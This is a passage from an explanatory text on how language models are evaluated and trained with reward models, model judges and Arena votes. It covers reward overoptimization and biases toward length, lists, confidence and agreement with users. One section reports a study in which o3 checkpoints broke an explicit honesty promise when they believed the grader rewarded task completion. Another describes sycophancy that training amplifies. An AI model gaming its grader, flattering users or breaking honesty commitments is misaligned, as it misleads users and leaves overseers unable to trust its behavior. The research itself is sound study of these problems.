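where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 points, the best of about 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

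Random errors in the scores explain only part of this. If a score is true quality plus independent noise with as much spread as quality itself, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. Picking high-scoring answers would then raise average quality by less than it raises the scores, but would never lower it. The fall in the gold score needs another cause, such as answers so unlike the training examples that the reward model's scores for them are badly wrong.

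In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

More ratings allow more optimization, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

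√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8. It therefore doubles the drift that the data can support, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. Direct preference optimization does not escape the problem, since Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall there. In both of these studies, "true" quality means the score of a larger model, so they show how one model's errors grow relative to another's, and only indirectly what people would think.

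### Length, lists and confidence

Researchers have to separate features that usually occur together to find out what a reward model gets wrong. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that people who vote on pairs of chatbot answers favor well-formatted, long and confident ones, but also factually correct ones. A long answer may win because it is long or because it contains more of what the reader needed.

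In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Rewriting can accidentally change other features, so the model then rewrote each exaggerated answer without the exaggeration, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

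The tested models favored the list version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent. Across all five features, reward models disagreed with the majority of raters in 39.4 percent of cases. They disagreed more than 50 percent of the time on jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15 percent of the time on lists, because the raters liked lists too. A developer who wants fewer lists therefore can't attribute the problem to reward model error, since the models learned that preference from people.

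Small tendencies in the training data can become strong ones in the reward model. In a sample of the data behind these reward models, when only one of two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested how such tendencies grow by planting errors in the training data. In 0.7 percent of the training pairs, an answer in bold beat an identical answer without bold, and in another 1.4 percent a list won for no good reason. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold answers 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent. The planted pairs probably had so much influence because only formatting could explain the choice.

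Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models could tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. Lengthening the right solution from about 171 words to 477 made an older reward model more likely to choose it, but made several newer ones less likely to. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer had that opening, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. Training a language model on such scores teaches it to leave out expressions of uncertainty.

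Reward models also favor elaborate answers outside mathematics. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected votes in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer. Five reward models agreed with those votes only 20 to 51 percent of the time. The cases were chosen to be hard, so these figures don't represent a reward model's usual accuracy. The researchers then edited the last layer of each reward model to reduce its dependence on features such as length and confidence. This raised the weakest model's agreement from 20 to 56 percent. Language models optimized against the edited version of that reward model wrote less padding and flattered users less, and the quality of their answers was judged to be about the same.

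Correcting a bias in one feature of a model's answers, such as length, can shift the problem to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same either way, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have considered the penalty a success. The researchers also reviewed 30 published remedies for such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind.

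### Agreeing with the user

Agreement is the most harmful of these features when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

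Optimization then amplifies the difference. If a starting model agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time and agreement earns one extra point of reward, the formula for the trained model multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the model agrees 40 percent of the time, and with β = 0.25, 93 percent. As predicted, a larger N in the best-of-N experiments made agreement more common on prompts where it scored higher and rarer on the others.

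So the same training can make a model more truthful on one question and more sycophantic on another, depending on which answers raters rewarded. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with the thumbs-up button in a chat program, because that person is likely to share any mistake in the prompt. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

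They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the amplification, a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. This penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a language model could learn to exploit the detector's errors as well.

### Loss of variety

Training with an accurate reward model can still make answers more alike. In the example of the 100 people who split 60 to 40 between answers A and B, the starting model might write both equally often. After training with β = 0.1, it writes A 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of people prefer B.

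Raters also seem to favor familiar text, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and found that the answer a base model considered more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. If the reward contains α times the log-probability of the answer under the starting model, the trained model becomes

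π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where r_true is the part of the reward that reflects actual usefulness. When several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. Three equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent end up at 78, 17 and 5 percent if γ is 3, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to a third. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. They used probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so these estimates are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

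Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

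Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question look similar on this scale whatever ideas they contain. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody collected human answers for comparison. The river metaphor still appeared in 80.5 percent of answers from 15 newer models.

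Preference training is not the only stage that reduces variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage. They compared the meanings of 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety:

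| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety, especially in the Think version, which learned from the output of only two other models. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

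Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. But stories also became more alike as they improved. A model judge rated the stories of the finished Think and Instruct models above the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, although they were 63 percent less varied. Someone who reads one story benefits, but a teacher who gets 30 of them from a class may notice that they have the same plot.

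Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore the lost variety on their own. They tested this by turning off the Think model's reasoning, and the variety did not return. Changing the request works better. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once, without probabilities, does about as well, so the probabilities may not cause the improvement.

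### Rubrics, checklists and checkers

Developers can make a reward model less prone to error by narrowing what it judges. A rubric lists separate criteria, and a model checks the answer against each one. For the question of whether decaf contains caffeine, a rubric might give three points for the correct "yes", one for a rough amount and one for staying under 80 words. A short, correct answer that leaves out the amount gets four points out of five, or a reward of 0.8. Flattery, bold type and a confident tone earn no points. A checklist works the same way without the weights, and a verifiable reward uses a program instead of a model to check the answer.

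Training on human preferences also changes the kind of error. When a program rewards a wrong answer, a developer can fix the bug. But a reward model that gives flattery high scores because raters prefer it is predicting their choices correctly, so more ratings of the same kind will not help.

Training on a narrow reward improves what the reward measures but can neglect or damage other qualities. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model using only checkers for the reward, it met far more of the users' conditions but gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The version of Olmo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning produced nearly as much variety as the base model, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time because its training didn't reward good stories.

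Criteria can also be proxies for one another. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning risks, a longer answer has more chances to earn it, so the model may learn to write longer answers even though the rubric doesn't list length. The analysis by Lamparth and colleagues covers any single-number reward, including scores from rubrics and programs. They recommend checking the answers a model writes after training, and tracking length, confidence and agreement together, because a reward that looks unbiased on old answers can still make new ones worse.

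### Learning what the grader rewards

Biases like these come from features of the answers. A model can also learn to work out what earns a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores it in training. Where the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves like one that tries to help users, so nobody can tell the two apart by their scores.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

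The models were copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model's behavior depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. The copy from late in training broke the promise about 87 percent of the time even before it read any of the documents, so the documents' largest effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding evaluations with harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied between evaluations.

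In an example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request because it had seen a note that the grader rewarded even numbers. These copies are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and models sometimes recognize such a setup as a test. Still, Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because following the grader works in almost every training task.

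### Why next-token loss can get worse

Users can like a model more after post-training even though it predicts ordinary text less well. If the starting model matched human writing exactly, any change to its probabilities would raise its loss by the forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π). For the three invented answers in the first table, using β = 1 adds 0.41 nats of loss per answer and raises the average reward from 0.50 to 1.21. Using β = 0.25 adds 3.80 nats and raises the average reward to 1.90. Most of the added loss comes from the answer that misses the point. People do write such answers, so a model must give them some probability to predict text well, even though a good assistant should avoid them.

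The same applies to everything else that raters mark down or that fine-tuning data leaves out, such as typos, digressions and unusual opinions. As a result, instruction tuning raised the loss on human text in Cao and colleagues' measurements.

Random choices are an extreme case. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked tuned models to pick an option at random, with equal probability. More than 94 percent of the replies were the same option, and its logit was sometimes more than 14 nats above the others, or odds of over a million to one. If a text records fair coin flips, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 nats per flip, but a model with a 14-nat gap between heads and tails would have a loss of about 7.

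Ouyang and colleagues limited the side effects of preference training by mixing in some next-token training on the kind of text the model first learned from. The remaining loss of predictive accuracy matters little to someone who only wants an answer. It matters more to researchers who use the model to simulate survey respondents, because the model now underestimates how often people say things that raters dislike.

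## Model judges and human votes as measures of quality

Developers measure qualities that a simple program can't, such as the clarity of an explanation, by having another language model judge the answers or by collecting votes from people. Both methods can compare models whose losses are not comparable. But the results also depend on factors other than quality, such as the order and length of the answers and who judges them.

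### From a prompt to a score

In a pairwise judgment, a model judge compares two answers to the same question. Suppose a user asks why leaves change color in autumn, and a developer wants to know whether model X or model Y answers better. A program inserts the question and both answers into a fixed prompt, labeling X's answer A and Y's answer B. The prompt includes instructions to explain which answer is clearer and more accurate, and to finish with "A", "B" or "tie". The program records the verdict, then repeats the process with the answers swapped.

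If X wins both times, it gets one point. If the judge picks the same label both times, its choice depended on the position of the answers, so X gets half a point. Here are invented verdicts for four questions:

| Question | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Points for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (X wins) | B (X wins) | 1 |
| 2 | A (X wins) | A (Y wins) | 0.5 |
| 3 | B (Y wins) | A (Y wins) | 0 |
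| 4 | A (X wins) | B (X wins) | 1 |

X's win rate is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5 percent. It would have been 75 percent if X's answer had always come first, and 50 percent if it had always come second.

The rubrics that developers use as training rewards also work for evaluation. The judge sees one answer at a time and decides on each criterion separately. A program then adds up the points, and the developer averages the scores over many questions.

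Scoring one answer at a time against a rubric avoids position bias, but the score depends on how strict the judge is. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises using model judges to compare two outputs, which they do well, rather than to measure quality on an absolute scale.

### Agreement with people

Model judges became popular after a 2023 study of MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the study reported high agreement between model judges and people, but also that the judges favored longer answers, their own answers and answers in a certain position. Those judges are now obsolete, so the agreement figures are mainly of historical interest.

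In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how often current model judges agree with users about data analysis reports. Users submitted a question with their own data, received full reports from two unnamed models, and voted for one. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2 percent of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Model rankings based on the judges' votes correlated at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking based on users' votes.

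The judges disagreed with users in a consistent direction. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for the average judge. The judges more often chose the report whose author had made more tool calls, and in their explanations they emphasized validation and statistical support. In one comparison, the user chose the report with stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other report. Two of them praised it for not treating a non-significant result as evidence that two groups were the same.

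In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report 68 to 78 percent of the time, while users chose it 41 percent of the time. But the judges may have been wrong about which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove that users preferred wrong analyses.

Only one user voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a collection in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of answers, and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of the pairs. A judge that disagrees with one person a third of the time may therefore be about as reliable as another person.

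Models do better when people have agreed on what to look for. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how well models and crowd workers matched human coders when sorting passages of text according to a codebook. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average alpha was 0.329 for models and 0.199 for crowd workers. Neither average is high, but the models were closer to the coders in 11 of 14 studies.

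### Position bias

A judge that always picks the first answer is biased, even though it gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore tested separately whether a judge picks the same answer when the prompt is repeated and when the order of the answers is swapped. They also measured which position the judge favors.

Jha tested three fairly small open models as judges. When the two answers switched places, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reversed its verdict on 44.6 percent of pairs, Qwen3.6-27B on 24.5 percent and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on 23.7 percent. Running both orders and counting reversals as ties keeps the first answer from gaining an advantage, but it doesn't show which answer in those pairs is better. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, only 55 percent of pairs got the same verdict in both orders.

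The required output format can matter as much as the order of the answers. Jha kept the prompt and settings the same but asked one judge for a single token instead of a JSON object. The two sets of verdicts agreed on only 47.2 percent of 500 pairs. With the single-token format, the judge chose the second answer much more often, with 146 verdicts moving from A to B and three from B to A. When Jha supplied the opening of the JSON object and read the probabilities of the next token, agreement with the original verdicts rose to 94.6 percent, so the few tokens before the verdict had evidently changed it.

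### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, researchers give the judge two answers that differ in length but not in content. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, does this with pairs that ought to end in a tie, and defines

bias = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 10, and calls the other 10 ties, its bias toward longer answers is 0.4.

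Such a test also needs to show the judge each pair in both orders. In this set of 50 pairs, the longer answer comes first in 34. If a judge saw each pair only in that order and always picked the first answer, it would get a length bias of 0.36 even though length didn't affect its choices. The paper's pairs for testing formatting always put the markdown version first, so the same judge would get the maximum formatting bias of 1.

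*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that model judges of answers about images were even more vulnerable to length than to order. But model judges don't always choose the longer text more often than people do. In the study by Sun and colleagues, users chose the report with more words slightly more often than the judges did, and the report with more pages 11.3 percentage points more often.

Developers can tell the judge in writing to mark down unnecessary length. They can also leave the judge alone and correct the win rate afterwards. AlpacaEval, which compares each model's answers with a reference model's, does this with a length-controlled win rate. In simplified form, it fits

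P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s))))

where Δ is how much longer X's answer is, s is the standard deviation of these differences, θ is X's advantage at equal length, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts little more than a large one.

Suppose θ is 0.1, φ is 0.6 and X's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. X then wins about 64 percent of the time. Setting Δ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, 52.5 percent. This adjustment removes most of X's lead, including any part that came from useful content in the extra words.

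### Self-preference

A model judge that favors its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that asking a model to compare its own text with another model's isn't enough to separate these explanations.

Researchers can test whether a model judge favors its own model family by having judges from several families assess the same answers. If a judge prefers its own family's answers 60 percent of the time, and judges from other families prefer those answers 55 percent of the time, only the five-point difference suggests self-preference. Researchers can also use questions with known answers and check whether the judge favors its own family's answers even when they are wrong.

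The usual correction for self-preference is to use a judge from a different family than the models it compares. This may not be enough, because *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favor models that merely behave like them. It also cites evidence that same-family preference persists when judges use rubrics, and work connecting self-preference to perplexity. If judges favor text they find easy to predict, their scores partly measure next-token loss, which they were supposed to supplement.

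### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known collection of human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user enters any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by 2026.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models, but gives each language model one rating instead of scoring every answer. On the usual scale,

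P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. This works better than comparing raw win rates because some models face stronger opponents than others. It also allows comparisons between models that never met. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76 percent of the time.

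Human voters also have biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned some one-model chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the regression.

### How many comparisons are enough

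For a win rate near 50 percent, the number of independent comparisons needed for a 95 percent margin of error m is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / m²

For a margin of two percentage points, m is 0.02 and n is 2,401. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons:

| Margin around a 50% win rate | Comparisons | Margin in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 384 | ±35 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | ±21 |
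| ±2 points | 2,401 | ±14 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | ±7 |

If X's true win rate is 52 percent, even a test of 2,400 comparisons has only about a 50 percent chance of showing that X is better. The developer needs about 4,900 comparisons for an 80 percent chance.

The comparisons also have to be independent. Ten votes on each of 240 prompts make 2,400 votes, but if a prompt suits one model, most of its ten voters may prefer that model. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the result is about as precise as one from 650 independent votes, and the margin of error grows from 2 to 3.8 percentage points. Showing the same pair to a judge twice, once in each order, doesn't give two independent comparisons either. Adding more comparisons also doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them.

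Small differences at the top of a leaderboard mean little. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking in early September 2026 with 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 ± 4 points from 72,099 votes. A two-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3 percent, and confirming it would take more than 100,000 direct comparisons.

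Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Fable 5's interval runs from 1,502 to 1,512 and Opus 4.6's from 1,501 to 1,509. These intervals overlap, so Arena treats the two models as tied.

Sun and colleagues compared the judges with users on 500 pairs, so each judge's agreement rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The results show that the judges do better than guessing, but 500 pairs are too few to show which judge is best.

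### Style control

In 2024, the organizers of Chatbot Arena tried to find out how much voters were responding to length and formatting. The method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes, adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The β values are the models' strengths before conversion to rating points. The z values measure the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold phrases and lists, and the γ values are the effects of those differences. For length, z is a rescaled version of

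(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally good opponent wins 56 percent of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists.

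The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had ranked level with much larger models partly because of how their answers looked. The size of the correction depends on which features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, to 8th when it controlled only for markdown, and to 10th when it controlled for both.

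These results may mean that style distorts the votes. If a model can gain 43 points by writing more, developers will teach it to write more, whether or not readers learn anything from the extra text. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena that differed from the one it released. The organizers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI reports that this version answered the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but did not give the time.

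The other reading is that style is part of quality. Readers want a clear layout and a full explanation, so a ranking that excludes them leaves out some of what people value. Sun and colleagues argue that figures and tables help users find the main results, so a preference for them need not be superficial. Style is also hard to separate from substance. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, but a warm tone may be what someone wants in a letter of condolence.

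The regression can't settle this because nobody assigned the lengths at random. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may make it both longer and better. In that case, subtracting the effect of length also removes some real quality. The style-controlled ranking is the better choice for a developer whose app shows plain text, since users won't see the headings. If the app displays the model's formatting, the ordinary ranking is closer to what users will experience.

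### Private testing and selective scores

Developers can also gain rating points by choosing which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

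Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, entered to show the effect of luck, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that enters several copies and keeps the highest score benefits from that noise.

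The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports both a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ, and estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for luck alone. If 50 identical models each got 3,000 votes, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average, and new votes would gradually reduce the error.

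If the versions really differ, choosing the best one brings a lasting gain. Arena approves of this because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will find the version that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be best for other users. Their dispute depends partly on whether the votes measure quality or style.

Singh and colleagues also criticized unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2 and 20.4 percent of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the gain in human votes could be different.

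Arena also put the share of open models at 40.9 percent, in reply to a claim of 8.8 percent. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open", since Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent. With open-weight models included, their total is 38.6 percent.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies choosing their best score. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best.

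### A judge trained on votes

Arena also uses votes to train a judge. In its AutoEval system, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 2026, a reward model compares a new model's answers with existing ones, and the results go into the usual rating formula. Arena says this reward model predicts votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than judges such as GPT-5, and that its ratings of new models have a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, the reward model picked the better one over 90 percent of the time.

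These are the company's own figures, but the improvement over general-purpose judges is plausible, since the reward model was trained on votes from the same voters it predicts. For the same reason, it will reproduce their preference for longer answers. A high rank correlation doesn't mean that individual verdicts are reliable, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out when the verdicts are combined into a rating.

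### Experts and casual voters

Jha compared the judgments of crowd workers and experts. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6 percent of the time and named opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. These disagreements cancelled out in the overall rankings, where both groups put the six models in the same order.

That was partly luck, because the six models were fairly far apart. Switching from one group to the other changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Jha calculates that changes of this size would reorder a six-model leaderboard 28 percent of the time, a ten-model leaderboard 86 percent of the time, and a 20-model leaderboard almost every time.

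All three of Jha's model judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. How well a judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends on which humans the developer hired.

Arena has a separate ranking for expert prompts, which make up 5.5 percent of all prompts. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, based on data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind Grok 4.1 in the general ranking but 105 points ahead on expert prompts. Its expected win rate against Grok was 49 percent in the general ranking and 65 percent on expert prompts. Arena identifies expert prompts by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need, and does not check users' qualifications, so the difference may come from harder questions as much as from more demanding voters.

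Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Its examples include a winning answer that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The figure is hard to interpret because two experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other almost as often, and because Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that casual votes are poor.

### Votes and later usefulness

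People usually vote on an answer before they have used it. Someone who asks for a recipe votes before cooking it, and someone who asks a factual question often can't tell which of two confident answers is right.

Users' actions can also conflict with their votes. In the study by Sun and colleagues, when both analyses in a pair finished, the one that took longer won 69.3 percent of the time, which suggests that users value thorough work more than speed. But when one model had finished and the user stopped the other, 80.6 percent of the stops came within ten minutes, less than the 12 minutes that the average analysis took.

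Arena began ranking models by users' behavior in June 2026, with a leaderboard for agents. The leaderboard counts events such as downloading a file, asking for another attempt, expressing disapproval and correcting the model. These signals are closer to real use than votes are, but they need careful definitions. Until September, the score for responding to corrections measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. Arena now bases this score on every turn it can judge.

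A download shows that the user wanted the file, but not that the file was correct or still useful a week later. To find that out, researchers would have to follow up with the same users after they finished the work, or check the results themselves.

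## Combining several layers of evaluation

No single test covers everything a model's users care about. Developers therefore evaluate a new version in several layers, generally starting with the cheapest, and keep monitoring it after release.

### From held-out loss to monitoring

The costs and delays in this table are rough and vary a lot between companies.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Cost and delay |
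|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Text kept out of training | Average loss | Very cheap, available throughout training |
| Probes of the base model | Questions with solved examples | Accuracy over one or many attempts | Hours |
| Programmatic checks | Prompts with checkable conditions | Pass rates, share of answers that loop | Hours, little more than the cost of the answers |
| Repeated and paraphrased runs | The same tasks, many times and in other words | Share of tasks solved every time | Many times the cost of a single run |
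| Model judges | Pairs of answers, or answers and a rubric | Win rates or points | Hours |
| Human comparisons | Pairs of answers | Preferences and comments | Days or weeks, paid by the hour |
| Limited live test | Requests from a small share of users | Ratings and usage | Days or weeks, some risk to users |
| Monitoring after release | Everyone's requests | Complaints, corrections, trends | Continuous, after users are exposed |

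Held-out loss gives the earliest warning. If a bug scrambles part of the training data, the loss may jump within hours, long before there is a product to test. But the loss can't reveal a fault that post-training or decoding adds later.

Developers use probes to test the base model for particular abilities. To get usable answers from it, they put a few solved examples in the prompt or give every candidate model the same short fine-tuning. The fine-tuning can expose a model that has a good loss but learns little from further training, as some did in the weight decay experiments. Probes miss habits that come from post-training, such as flattery.

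Programmatic checks can find broken JSON, an answer over the word limit, or a 30-token phrase repeated 20 times. But they pass any well-formed answer, even if it is wrong or unreadable.

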